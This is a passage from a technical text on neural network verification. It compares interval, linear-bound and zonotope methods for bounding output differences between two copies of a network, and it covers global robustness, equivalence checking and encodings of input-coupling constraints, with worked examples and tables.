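So far the calculation has not used ε. An interval analysis cannot represent the coupling constraint, even if the verifier receives it as part of the query. Miné's *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* describes intervals as expressing only conditions of the form c₁ ≤ v ≤ c₂ on a single variable v. A condition such as x − x′ ≤ ε relates two variables, so it needs a richer representation, which the paper develops for program analysis.

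At best, an interval analysis starts from the smallest box that contains all the coupled pairs. That box is D × D for every ε, because each x in D is coupled with itself, and so x and x′ each range over all of D. This holds even at ε = 0, when the two inputs are equal and the true difference is zero.

For the example network, the bound stays at 3 while the true maximum, 2ε, shrinks:

| ε | Share of the box that satisfies the constraint | True maximum | Interval bound | Overestimate |
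|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 0.2 | 3 | 15 times |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.02 | 3 | 150 times |

Global robustness matters most for small perturbations, which is where the bound is worst.

Boetius and Leue's encoding, x′ = clip(x + t), does turn the inputs into a box, but the interval bound is no better. Before clipping, interval arithmetic at ε = 0.1 gives each coordinate of x + t the interval

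[0, 1] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.1, 1.1]

Athavale and colleagues (2026) show that an encoding with this wider interval can produce false counterexamples. The wider interval also loosens the bound on the difference. In the second copy, h₁′ now has the interval [0, 2.2], h₂′ has [0, 1.2] and the output has [0, 3.4]. Subtracting this output interval from [0, 3] gives [−3.4, 3].

Clipping restores [0, 1] and therefore the old bound of [−3, 3]. This version's weights are no longer block-diagonal, because x feeds both copies. But the verifier stores only a separate interval for each neuron, so it loses the link through x after the first layer. Linear bounds can preserve such a link by using the same input symbols in both copies.

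### Cases where the loss is smaller

The factorisation suggests that interval bounds might do better when the input region is narrow, when ε is large, or when the network has tight single-run bounds.

Narrower regions reduce the bound because they reduce the single-run width. Within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), the example's output has the interval [0.8, 1.4], so two outputs from this region differ by at most 0.6, far below the spread of 2 over the whole domain. But the bound is still vacuous within the region, since the true outputs there lie in [0.8, 1.2], a spread of 0.4. The bound also still does not depend on ε. It is 0.6 both for pairs at most 0.1 apart, where the true maximum is 0.2, and for pairs at most 0.001 apart, where the true maximum is 0.002.

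The relative error need not improve at all. In the scalar example, narrowing x from [−1, 1] to [0.9, 1] gives the bound

[1.89, 2.1] − [1.8, 2] = [−0.11, 0.3]

The interval has a width of 0.41. The true difference lies in [0.09, 0.1], which has a width of 0.01, so the interval is still 41 times as wide as it needs to be.

The absolute improvement is predictable. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the output radius of a deep network without ReLUs is the product of the matrices |W⁽ⁱ⁾| times the input radius. ReLU never widens an interval, so the same product is an upper bound for ReLU networks. In the example, the output width is therefore at most 8ρ for a region of radius ρ.

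Many narrow regions together can therefore prove a useful global bound, as long as every coupled pair lies inside at least one of them. The regions have to overlap, because regions that only touch would miss pairs on opposite sides of a shared edge. For ε = 0.1, the 9 intervals [0, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3], ..., [0.8, 1] are enough for each input, which gives 81 squares for the example. Each square has radius 0.1, so the largest bound is 0.8, which is four times the true maximum but no longer vacuous. However, n inputs scaled to [0, 1] require 9ⁿ regions, so a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, would need 59,049.

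When ε is large enough, the coupling constraint excludes nothing, so ignoring it loses no precision. In the example, ε = 1 allows every pair in the box, so the true maximum difference is R. The remaining overestimate of 1.5 comes entirely from the single-run bounds. This confirms that the product of boxes loses only the coupling, but the case is no use for verification because even a perfect verifier would return a vacuous bound at that ε.

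Training can make single-run bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues put interval bounds into the training objective and found that networks adapt until the bounds are tight. Mao and colleagues measured the effect as tightness, the exact output width divided by the interval width, on the image dataset CIFAR-10. They compared interval-based training with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images that an attack has found:

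| Training | Perturbation | Tightness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| Interval-based | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| Interval-based | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

A tightness of 0.001 means the interval is about 1,000 times wider than the exact range, while 0.977 means it is only about 2% wider. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports a similar trade-off. Training with larger perturbations brings interval bounds closer to those of affine arithmetic, a form of linear bounds, but makes good accuracy harder to reach.

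We can infer little about global robustness from these measurements. Mao and colleagues computed tightness for very small boxes around individual images, in the limit where no neuron changes sign. Many neurons change sign over a whole domain, and the ratio could be quite different there.

In principle, interval bounds on a single run of a network can be exact. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any target function, rounded to floating-point numbers, some network computes the rounded function exactly and has interval bounds that match its true output range on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem does not show that ordinary training will find such a network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves negative results and concludes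 that requiring a network to be analysable with intervals is severely limiting.

The bound on the difference is vacuous even for a network whose single-run bounds are exact. Removing h₂ from the example leaves f = x₁ + x₂, whose interval [0, 2] is exact. The bound on the composed network is then 2 for every ε. The true maximum is still 2ε, so at ε = 0.001 the bound is 1,000 times the true maximum.

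## Linear bounds on the composed network

Linear bounds express every neuron in terms of the inputs, so they can preserve some of the similarity between the two copies that intervals discard. When the copies share an input, linear bounds cancel much of what the two runs have in common, and errors enter only at unstable neurons. Papers on the subject tend to be pessimistic about how much similarity the bounds preserve. Paulsen and colleagues ran existing verifiers on merged pairs of networks and reported "worst-case" growth of the output range in all of them. That description is right when the copies have separate inputs.

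### Separate inputs

In global robustness, x and x′ are different variables. To find an upper bound on f(x) − f(x′), CROWN starts at the output, with weight 1 on the first copy and −1 on the second, and works backwards. No weight links the copies, so the substitutions in one copy never involve the other. In the first copy they produce the usual upper expression for a single run, U(x). In the second copy all the signs are opposite, so the verifier uses lower lines where it would otherwise use upper ones. The result is minus the usual lower expression, L(x′):

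f(x) − f(x′) ≤ U(x) − L(x′)

For the example network this becomes

g ≤ (1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5) − ((1 + α)x₁′ + (1 − α)x₂′)

The verifier then needs the largest value of this expression over the input region, which is usually a box. For instance, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN proves that a function is positive on a hyper-rectangle by computing a linear lower bound and minimizing it there. In a box, x and x′ vary independently, so the maximum of U(x) − L(x′) is the maximum of U minus the minimum of L. In the example, this is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, and by symmetry the full bound is [−2.5, 2.5].

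The improvement from 3 to 2.5 comes only from tighter bounds on each single run. As with intervals, the verifier subtracts one single-run range from another, so the bound does not depend on ε and is vacuous for every network. Better slopes cannot change this, because each slope affects only one of the two terms. At best, they give the exact output range of a single run, which makes the bound R.

Linear bounds do have one advantage over interval arithmetic here. Their expression for g still contains x₁ and x₁′ with coefficients of opposite sign, so a limit on x₁ − x₁′ could tighten the bound at the last step. Interval arithmetic has only numerical bounds by then, so it cannot use such a limit.

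### The same input in both copies

In equivalence checking, both networks receive the same x, as they do when a network is compared with itself (global robustness with ε = 0). The upper bound on the difference between their outputs is then U(x) − L(x), and like terms cancel before the verifier maximizes it. For the functions 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1], the subtraction gives 0.1x and the exact range [−0.1, 0.1], whereas interval arithmetic gave [−4.1, 4.1].

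This cancellation is exact as long as every neuron is stable. A weighted sum of linear expressions in x is also linear in x, and a stable ReLU either leaves its expression unchanged or replaces it with 0. Both hidden neurons of the example are stable within 0.1 of the input (0.7, 0.3), and f = 2x₁ there. Subtracting the network from itself gives 2x₁ − 2x₁ = 0. Interval bounds on the same region still give [−0.8, 0.8].

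The cancellation is no longer exact when neurons are unstable. Paulsen and colleagues add a ReLU to each of the scalar functions, so the difference becomes max(0, 2.1x) − max(0, 2x) for x in [−1, 1]. Its true range is [0, 0.1]. If the verifier replaces each ReLU with constant limits, as the tool ReluVal does, the bound is [0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1]. Sloping limits give a tighter bound. The upper line for the first function is 1.05x + 1.05, and a suitable lower line for the second is 1.05x, so the difference is at most 1.05. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −1. The interval [−1, 1.05] is half as wide as the one from constant limits, but still about 20 times as wide as the true range.

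The zonotope for the example network shows which terms fail to cancel. With the same input symbols e₁ and e₂ in both copies, the shared part of the outputs, 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂, cancels and leaves

f − f′ = 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′

The two remaining symbols represent the approximation errors at h₂ and at h₂′, the matching neuron in the other copy. The verifier created them separately, so it treats them as independent and computes a bound of [−0.5, 0.5] on the difference, although the true difference is 0. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives the general case in the same form, subtracting the coefficients of the input symbols and keeping each network's error symbols separate.

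Athavale and colleagues print [−1, 1] for the same comparison, because they use the larger error coefficient noted earlier, 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Rounding the weight −1 to −0.9, as in the earlier equivalence example, changes little. The second hidden neuron of the rounded network has its input in [−0.9, 1], and the best linear bounds on the change in output are about [−0.5, 0.53]. Linear bounds are nearly six times narrower than interval bounds here, but about ten times wider than the truth:

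| Comparison | True difference | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, ε = 0.1 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−3, 3] | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| Same input, one rounded weight | [0, 0.1] | [−3, 3] | [−0.5, 0.53] |
| Same input, identical networks | 0 | [−3, 3] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

### Where the relaxation gap comes from

The 0.5 in the last row is the relaxation gap of h₂. The gap is this large because a straight line bounding the ReLU must stay on one side of its graph.

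Suppose a neuron's input s lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. A line that stays above ReLU has a height of at least 0 at s = l and at least u at s = u. The point s = 0 lies between these ends, at distance |l| from the left one and u from the right one, so the height of the line there is a weighted average of its heights at the ends:

height at 0 ≥ (u · 0 + |l| · u)/(u + |l|) = u|l|/(u + |l|)

A line that stays below ReLU is at most 0 at s = 0, so any upper line and any lower line are at least u|l|/(u + |l|) apart there.

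The triangle relaxation attains this minimum. Its height at s = 0 is −ul/(u − l), as given earlier, which equals the minimum because |l| = −l.

The interval [−0.2, 1.8] is as wide as the [−1, 1] of h₂ but lies mostly on one side of zero, and its gap is much smaller, at 0.18. The gap is always smaller than both u and |l|, so bounding an almost stable neuron loses little precision. For a given width, the gap is largest when the interval is centred on zero, where it is a quarter of the width.

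### The argument step by step

The claim that separate relaxation causes the loss rests on four premises:

1. Both copies receive the same input, so a neuron in the first hidden layer and its twin both receive the same number s.
2. The verifier describes s exactly, because s is a linear function of the input.
3. The verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately. It limits h in terms of s and h′ in terms of s, but has no constraint that contains both h and h′.
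4. At s = 0, each relaxation permits every value from 0 up to the relaxation gap.

The verifier must therefore allow for an input where h equals the gap and h′ equals 0. Its upper bound on h − h′ is then at least the gap, although h and h′ are always equal in the real network. In the example, this happens wherever x₁ = x₂. At (0.5, 0.5), both neurons are 0, but the relaxation also allows h₂ = 0.5 with h₂′ = 0.

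The result also limits what the same method can prove about global robustness. A pair of identical inputs satisfies the coupling constraint for every ε. A verifier that relaxes the copies separately over the whole domain therefore cannot prove a bound below 0.5 for the example, even if it enforces the coupling constraint exactly. The true maximum is 2ε, so the bound is loose whenever ε is below 0.25.

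One possible fix is for the verifier to relax each neuron better. Three such improvements exist, and the example is small enough to test each exactly.

### Better relaxations of each neuron

One improvement is to tune the slope of the lower line. α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, and according to Ladner and colleagues it optimises the bounds on intermediate layers and on the output together. For the example, the bound on h₂ − h₂′ is the largest value over [−1, 1] of

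(s + 1)/2 − αs = 0.5 + (0.5 − α)s

which is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1, and the best slope, 0.5, gives 0.5. Tuning therefore matters, since the verifier DeepPoly always uses 0 or 1 and would return [−1, 1] here. But no slope can do better than 0.5, because every lower line through the origin has the same height at s = 0.

Tuning the slopes helps more when several neurons are unstable at different inputs. An example is the network ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5) with x in [−1, 1], again compared with itself. Each neuron has a relaxation gap of 0.375. Lower lines parallel to the upper ones, as in a zonotope, leave the full gap at every input, so the bound is 0.75. Lower slopes of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second reduce it to 0.5, because the two neurons have their largest gaps at different values of x. No choice of slopes reduces the bound to the true difference,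 which is still 0.

Another improvement is to keep both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s, and pass all the constraints to a linear-programming solver. In the example, the solver maximises (s + 1)/2 − max(0, s), and the maximum is again 0.5, at s = 0. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the best convex relaxation of a single neuron is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex set containing the graph. For a ReLU with input s, that hull is the triangle, so no other convex relaxation in terms of s alone can improve on the solver's answer.

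Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past this limit by relaxing the neuron in terms of all the values that feed into it, instead of their weighted sum s. Over the square of inputs in the example, the tightest upper limits of this kind are

h₂ ≤ x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

The old upper line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of these two limits, so together the new limits are at least as tight everywhere. With them, f = x₁ + x₂ + h₂ is at most x₁ + 1, and therefore at most 2, which makes the single-run bound exact. At (0.5, 0.5), however, they still allow h₂ = 0.5, and the lower limit for the twin is still 0, so the bound on the difference stays at 0.5.

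### Relaxing a neuron together with its twin

The remaining option is to relax the two copies jointly. When both copies receive the same input, h = h′ = ReLU(s). The convex hull of the points (s, h, h′) that satisfy this is a flat triangle on which h = h′. A verifier that uses this joint hull therefore computes a difference of exactly 0, even though the relaxation still allows any h between 0 and 0.5 at s = 0.

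The argument extends to deeper networks. If the first hidden layers agree, the neurons in the next layer receive the same inputs as their twins, so the same joint relaxation applies. The bound is then 0 at every layer. The composed network is the same one that gave [−0.5, 0.5], so its construction cannot cause the loss of precision.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes relaxations of this general type for single networks. These multi-neuron relaxations take the convex hull of several neurons in the same layer together. Twins are in the same layer of the composed network, so a multi-neuron relaxation could cover them without any change to the network, but the verifier has to choose the right groups. If each copy has 50 neurons in a layer, the composed layer has 100 neurons and 4,950 possible pairs. Only 50 of those pairs are twins, and an ordinary merged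 file does not identify them.

For zonotopes, one could instead use the same error symbol in both copies. This is sound when the inputs are identical, because the approximation error depends only on s, but not when they differ. In the example, e₃ must be −1 when s = 0 and 1 when s = 1, so two runs with different values of s generally need different values of e₃. Methods that track the difference between twins handle this by also bounding how far apart their inputs are.

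### How later layers enlarge the error

The example has one unstable neuron per copy, with an output weight of 1. If that weight were 10, the same relaxation gap would produce a bound of [−5, 5] on the difference, which is still 0. With several unstable neurons, zonotope analysis multiplies each neuron's gap by the absolute value of its output weight and adds the results. Contributions from neurons with opposite-sign weights do not cancel, because different neurons have independent error symbols.

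A wide network can therefore lose much precision in a single layer. Paulsen and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons that recognises human activity from smartphone sensors. They merged it with a copy whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits, and let each of the 561 inputs vary by 0.1 around a recorded value. DeepPoly failed in all 100 cases to prove that the two networks' output scores, which range from about −20 to 20, stayed within 0.25 of each other.

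Depth adds to the problem. Suppose the example's output f feeds another neuron,

p = ReLU(f − 1)

Linear bounds place f in [0, 2.5], so the new neuron's input lies in [−1, 1.5]. It is unstable, with a relaxation gap of 1 · 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and its upper line has slope 0.6. When the network runs against itself, the earlier error of 0.5 passes through this slope and contributes 0.3. The new gap contributes another 0.6:

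0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.9

A linear program over all the triangles also gives a bound of 0.9. The true values of p lie in [0, 1], so its values at any two inputs differ by at most 1. Adding one neuron has raised the bound from a quarter of that maximum to nine tenths of it.

Some of this growth is indirect. With the exact range [0, 2] for f, the new neuron's input would lie in [−1, 1], the gap and the slope would both be 0.5, and the bound would be 0.75. The remaining 0.15 arises because the error at h₂ widened the range of the new neuron's input, which loosened that neuron's relaxation.

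An error from an early layer passes through every later layer and can widen many of the ranges computed there. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, report that even small errors usually grow considerably within a few layers, and that errors from the earliest layers are the most likely to explode. Their tool therefore prioritizes early neurons when allocating extra computation.

The paper illustrates the problem with a network of two inputs, each in [−2, 2], and two hidden layers of two neurons. The second network has the same weights rounded to whole numbers. One neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂), and its rounded counterpart computes ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). The inputs to the two ReLUs never differ by more than 0.4, but their relaxation gaps are 3.8 and 4. Each gap depends on the range of that neuron's own input, so the similarity between the two neurons doesn't reduce it.

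By the output, the linear expressions have moved far apart. The upper expression for the rounded network is 0.75x₁ − 2.25x₂ + 8.00, and the lower expression for the original is −0.94x₁ − 0.62x₂ − 6.51. Subtracting them gives, up to rounding,

1.68x₁ − 1.63x₂ + 14.5

The coefficients of x₁ had opposite signs, so subtracting them gave a coefficient of larger magnitude. The constants also add up, and they account for 14.5 of the upper limit in the final bound of [−21.83, 21.12]. If the two networks had separate inputs, the same expressions would give about [−23.6, 23.6], so sharing the input narrows the bound by only about a tenth. Linear bounds can thus benefit from the shared input in principle, but they lose most of that benefit after two layers of unstable neurons.

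Bounding each neuron jointly with its twin gives [−1.97, 1.42], which is almost 13 times narrower. This is evidence that the diagnosis from the one-neuron example also holds in a network with more than one hidden layer.

### Tests on merged networks

In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues tested existing verifiers on the task of comparing a network with itself. They merged two identical copies with a shared input and tried to prove with each tool that the outputs differed by less than a small tolerance. DeepPoly could not prove this given any amount of time, because it computes its bounds once and cannot refine them. ReluVal, which refines its bounds by splitting the input region, timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, directly bounds the differences between corresponding neurons in the two copies, and it finished the proof in less than a second.

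The running example suggests why splitting was so slow. If a verifier divides the input square into smaller squares of side w, h₂ is still unstable in every square that the line x₁ = x₂ crosses. The relaxation gap there is w/2, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires a side of about 0.02 and leaves 50 squares along the line. With more inputs, the set where a neuron changes sign has more dimensions, and many more boxes cross it.

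Paulsen and colleagues also merged the small network from their subtraction example with its rounded version. The inputs are x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]:

| Method | Bound on the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the two output ranges | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
| ReluVal on the merged network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
| Difference tracking | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

Merging the networks narrows the bound by only 17%, and one pair of neurons accounts for most of the remaining width. In the original network, one neuron's input is 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, which lies in [−2.9, 9.3], while the input of its rounded counterpart lies in [−2, 10]. Both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal replaces their upper limits with the constants 9.3 and 10. The next layer multiplies these by 2.1 and 2, giving 19.53 and 20. At the output, the terms in x₁ and x₂ almost cancel, and the constants make up nearly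 the whole bound.

The example somewhat overstates the weakness of linear bounds in general, because ReluVal's constant limits are cruder than sloping lines. The triangle relaxation would leave gaps of only about 2.2 and 1.7 at these two neurons. But the bound of [−21.83, 21.12] in *NeuroDiff* came from a verifier with sloping upper lines, so better lines alone do not solve the problem.

The experiments on image classifiers show how much depends on the input region. Paulsen and colleagues merged three networks for recognising handwritten digits with copies whose weights they had shortened to 16 bits, and tried to prove that the scores differed by less than 1. In one set of tests, all 784 pixels could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255. In the other, three pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. DeepPoly proved the following numbers of cases out of 100:

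| Hidden layers | All pixels vary slightly | Three pixels vary fully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | 34 | 100 |
| 2 layers of 512 neurons | 0 | 80 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0 | 100 |

Even for the largest network, with 4,096 hidden neurons in each copy, linear bounds on the merged network were tight enough for every three-pixel case. Fixing the other 781 pixels probably left far fewer neurons unstable, although Paulsen and colleagues did not report the counts. These results show that linear bounds can work on composed networks with a shared input, but they also suggest that success on small regions does not reliably predict success on large ones.

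More recent verifiers do better on composed networks. Teuber and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Habeeb and Prabhakar that challenged the pessimistic view, and they ran their own comparison on networks before and after pruning. α,β-CROWN proved equivalence in 121 cases for ACAS Xu and 175 for handwritten digits, while their specialised tool, VeryDiff, proved 150 and 352. α,β-CROWN also splits the problem into subproblems, so its initial bounds may still have been loose, but its results show that a general verifier can often recover the lost precision when both copies receive the same input.

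## Constraining the difference between the two inputs

With separate inputs, linear bounds on the example network gave 2.5 for every ε. Requiring the two inputs to be close can give a tighter bound, because most of their contribution to U(x) − L(x′) then cancels. A verifier can encode this requirement as linear constraints, as a change of variables, or as error symbols that the two copies share.

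In the unit square of pairs (x₁, x₁′), the coupling constraint keeps a band around the diagonal, which is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (ε, 0), (1, 1 − ε), (1, 1), (1 − ε, 1) and (0, ε). The constraint ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε bounds the difference in each coordinate separately, so the full set C of permitted pairs is a product of such hexagons, one per coordinate.

### Linear constraints

The most direct way to state the coupling constraint is −ε ≤ xᵢ − xᵢ′ ≤ ε for every coordinate. The linear program of Fukuda and colleagues contains these inequalities and the domain bounds on each input.

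Suppose the verifier gives the lower line of h₂′ the slope 0.5, parallel to the upper line of h₂. The difference between the two linear bounds is then

U(x) − L(x′) = 1.5(x₁ − x₁′) + 0.5(x₂ − x₂′) + 0.5

Each difference is at most ε, so

g ≤ 1.5ε + 0.5ε + 0.5 = 2ε + 0.5

At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.7, compared with 2.5 without the constraint. The true value is 0.2. This last step doesn't need a solver, because a linear expression reaches its maximum over a polygon at a corner, so the verifier only has to check six corners per coordinate.

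The slope of the lower line affects the result once the coupling constraint is added. Every slope from 0 to 1 gave 2.5 without the constraint. At ε = 0.1, slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1.15 with it, because the coefficients of x and x′ no longer match and part of each input's own range remains in the result.

No other slope improves on 0.7, and neither does a linear program that contains both triangles in full. To maximise g, the program sets h₂ to its upper limit, (s + 1)/2, and h₂′ to its lower limit, max(0, s′), where s = x₁ − x₂ and s′ = x₁′ − x₂′. With Δ₁ = x₁ − x₁′ and Δ₂ = x₂ − x₂′, we have s = s′ + Δ₁ − Δ₂, and the objective becomes

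Δ₁ + Δ₂ + (s′ + Δ₁ − Δ₂ + 1)/2 − max(0, s′) = 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.5 − |s′|/2

The maximum is again 2ε + 0.5, and it occurs where both differences equal ε and s′ = 0. One such pair is x = (0.6, 0.6) and x′ = (0.5, 0.5). The true outputs are 1.2 and 1.0, but the program allows h₂ = 0.5 and h₂′ = 0, which adds 0.5 to the difference.

A bound propagation tool that works only with boxes cannot use the constraint so easily. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes two ways to apply linear constraints in bound propagation. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input region to the smallest box that contains the permitted points, while complete clipping keeps the exact region. Relaxed clipping has no effect with the coupling constraint alone, because the smallest box around C is all of D × D. It helps once the verifier has restricted one of the inputs. For example, if x₁ is at most 0.5, relaxed clipping can limit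 x₁′ to at most 0.6.

The specification language also has to allow such constraints. Ladner and colleagues write that VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The tools may have been the obstacle, since version 1.0 had no precise syntax and each tool accepted a slightly different version of it. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the regular track had a version 2.0 specification, and the tools could handle most benchmarks in the new format.

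Numerical slack in the coupling constraint can produce false violations. In the example, δ = 0.2 is the smallest bound that holds for ε = 0.1. If a solver lets the inputs differ by 0.10001, it can find outputs that differ by 0.20002 and wrongly report a violation. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. The 2026 rules require the inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and allow a tolerance of 0.0001 only on the outputs.

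A solver that accepts general constraints can also handle couplings other than a uniform distance. Athavale and colleagues (2024) leave the condition on the two inputs open and extend Marabou, a solver based on the simplex method, to check it. For global fairness, the condition is that the two inputs differ in the sensitive attribute and are within ε of each other in every other attribute.

### Substituting x′ = x + t

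The substitution x′ = x + t, with each coordinate of t between −ε and ε, turns the input region into a box. This tightens linear bounds but not interval bounds, because x now appears in both copies and linear bounds can cancel its terms.

The simplest version ignores the edge of the domain, so at ε = 0.1 each coordinate of x′ ranges over [−0.1, 1.1]. This loosens the relaxation of the second copy in two places. The sum x₁′ + x₂′ can now be negative, so h₁′ becomes unstable, with a relaxation gap of 0.18. The input of h₂′ ranges over [−1.2, 1.2], so its gap grows from 0.5 to 0.6.

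A linear program over all the triangles gives a bound of 0.97 for this version. The maximum occurs at x = (0, 0) and x′ = (0.1, 0.1), where the true outputs are 0 and 0.2. The relaxation allows h₁′ to reach 0.37 and h₂′ 0.6, although their true values are 0.2 and 0. Both inputs lie inside the domain, so the looser bound comes entirely from the wider ranges.

The projection of Boetius and Leue keeps x′ inside the domain, but linear bounds have to relax its ReLUs too. At x₁ = 0 and t₁ = 0.1, the true value of x₁′ is 0.1, but the relaxed projection allows anything up to 0.183. The program can therefore treat the two inputs as 0.183 apart in each coordinate, and the bound becomes

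2 × 0.183 + 0.5 = 0.87

For small ε, the relaxed projection lets inputs near the edge differ by almost 2ε, so the part of the bound that depends on ε nearly doubles. The verifier could add |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ ε as an explicit constraint and get 0.7 again, but a verifier that accepts this constraint doesn't need the substitution.

### Four encodings that fail in a zonotope

A zonotope has no separate list of constraints, so any relation between x and x′ has to come from the error symbols that their expressions share. For each coordinate, Athavale and colleagues (2026) keep one expression for x, one for x′ and one for the difference x − x′. A pair belongs to the encoded set if some choice of symbol values produces both inputs and their difference at once.

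They reject several encodings before they reach one that works. For the domain [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, with every symbol between −1 and 1, the rejected encodings are:

| Encoding | x | x′ | x − x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common symbol | 0.5 + 0.5e | 0.5 + 0.5e | 0.1d |
| Independent symbols, subtracted | 0.5 + 0.5e | 0.5 + 0.5e′ | 0.5e − 0.5e′ |
| Independent symbols, separate difference | 0.5 + 0.5e | 0.5 + 0.5e′ | 0.1d |
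| One extra symbol | 0.5 + 0.5e | 0.5 + 0.5e + 0.1d | −0.1d |

**Common symbol.** This encoding is unsound. The difference has the correct range, [−0.1, 0.1], but the expressions for x and x′ are identical, so the encoding contains only pairs of equal inputs. It misses the pair x = 0 and x′ = 0.1, for instance. In the example network, subtracting the two outputs would give a bound of 0.5 for every ε. That bound is too low for any ε above 0.25. At ε = 0.4, for example, the true maximum is 0.8.

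Encoding the two inputs with independent symbols and subtracting them is sound, but it allows a difference anywhere in [−1, 1], ten times the permitted range. A linear program could restore the coupling constraint after propagation. In the example, this is enough to recover 0.7 because the range of each copy doesn't depend on ε. But a method that uses the difference while propagating bounds would have to work with [−1, 1] throughout, which is why Athavale and colleagues reject the encoding.

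**Independent symbols, separate difference.** Here the difference has the correct range, but its expression shares no symbols with x or x′. The cost appears when the verifier combines them. Their propagation method uses expressions such as (x − x′) − λx, and for λ = 0.5 this encoding gives

0.1d − 0.5(0.5 + 0.5e) = −0.25 − 0.25e + 0.1d, with range [−0.6, 0.1]

The lower end requires x = 1 and x − x′ = −0.1, which means x′ = 1.1. The upper end requires x = 0 and x′ = −0.1. Both values of x′ lie outside the domain, so the bound covers pairs that the property excludes.

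Using **one extra symbol** means substituting x′ = x + t without projection. This is sound but has the same defect, since x′ ranges over [−0.1, 1.1]. Reducing the coefficient of e from 0.5 to 0.4 would keep x′ inside [0, 1], but x would then cover only [0.1, 0.9], making the encoding unsound.

### The halo encoding

The encoding that works gives the two inputs one shared symbol e and one private symbol each, p for x and q for x′. For a coordinate with domain [l, u], centre c and half-width r, Athavale and colleagues define

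x = c + (r − ε/2)e + (ε/2)p

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)e + (ε/2)q

x − x′ = (ε/2)p − (ε/2)q

The shared symbol sets an anchor point, and each private symbol moves one input by up to ε/2 from it. The "halo" in the name is the set of points within that distance of the anchor. With the domain [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, the first input is 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05p and the second is 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05q.

Every pair that these expressions produce is permitted. Each input is at most (r − ε/2) + ε/2 = r from c, so both stay inside the domain. They differ by at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

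Conversely, the expressions produce every permitted pair. The shared symbol can place the anchor anywhere from l + ε/2 to u − ε/2. Given a permitted pair, let m be its midpoint. There are three cases:

- If m lies in the anchor's range, put the anchor at m. Each input is then half their distance from it, which is at most ε/2.
- If m is below that range, put the anchor at l + ε/2. Neither input is below l, so neither is more than ε/2 below the anchor. Neither is above m + ε/2 either, which is less than l + ε, so neither is more than ε/2 above it.
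- If m is above the range, the same argument applies at the upper end.

The encoding is therefore exact for any ε smaller than the width of the domain, and Athavale and colleagues report a proof of this, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The pair x = 0 and x′ = 0.1, which the common symbol did not cover, has e = −1, p = −1 and q = 1. With several inputs, each coordinate gets its own three symbols and can have its own ε.

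Because the encoding is exact, it also gives the true range for the combination that caused trouble before. With λ = 0.5, the expression (x − x′) − λx becomes

−0.25 − 0.225e + 0.025p − 0.05q, with range [−0.55, 0.05]

The corresponding extreme pairs are x = 0.9 with x′ = 1, and x = 0.1 with x′ = 0, all inside the domain. The range is narrower than [−0.6, 0.1] by ε/2 at each end, so the advantage grows with ε.

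The encoding can now replace the inputs in the example. If the verifier still relaxes the two copies separately, the earlier zonotope expressions for the outputs are

f(x) = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃

f(x′) = 1.5x₁′ + 0.5x₂′ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃′

where e₃ and e₃′ are the error symbols of h₂ and h₂′. Subtraction removes the constants and the shared input symbols:

g = 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₃′

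At ε = 0.1, the private symbols contribute 0.15 through the first input and 0.05 through the second. The two independent errors contribute 0.25 each. The total is 0.7, the same as with the linear constraints, but the verifier can compute it directly from the coefficients without solving an optimisation problem.

| Way of stating the constraint | Bound at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| x′ = x + t, no projection | 0.97 |
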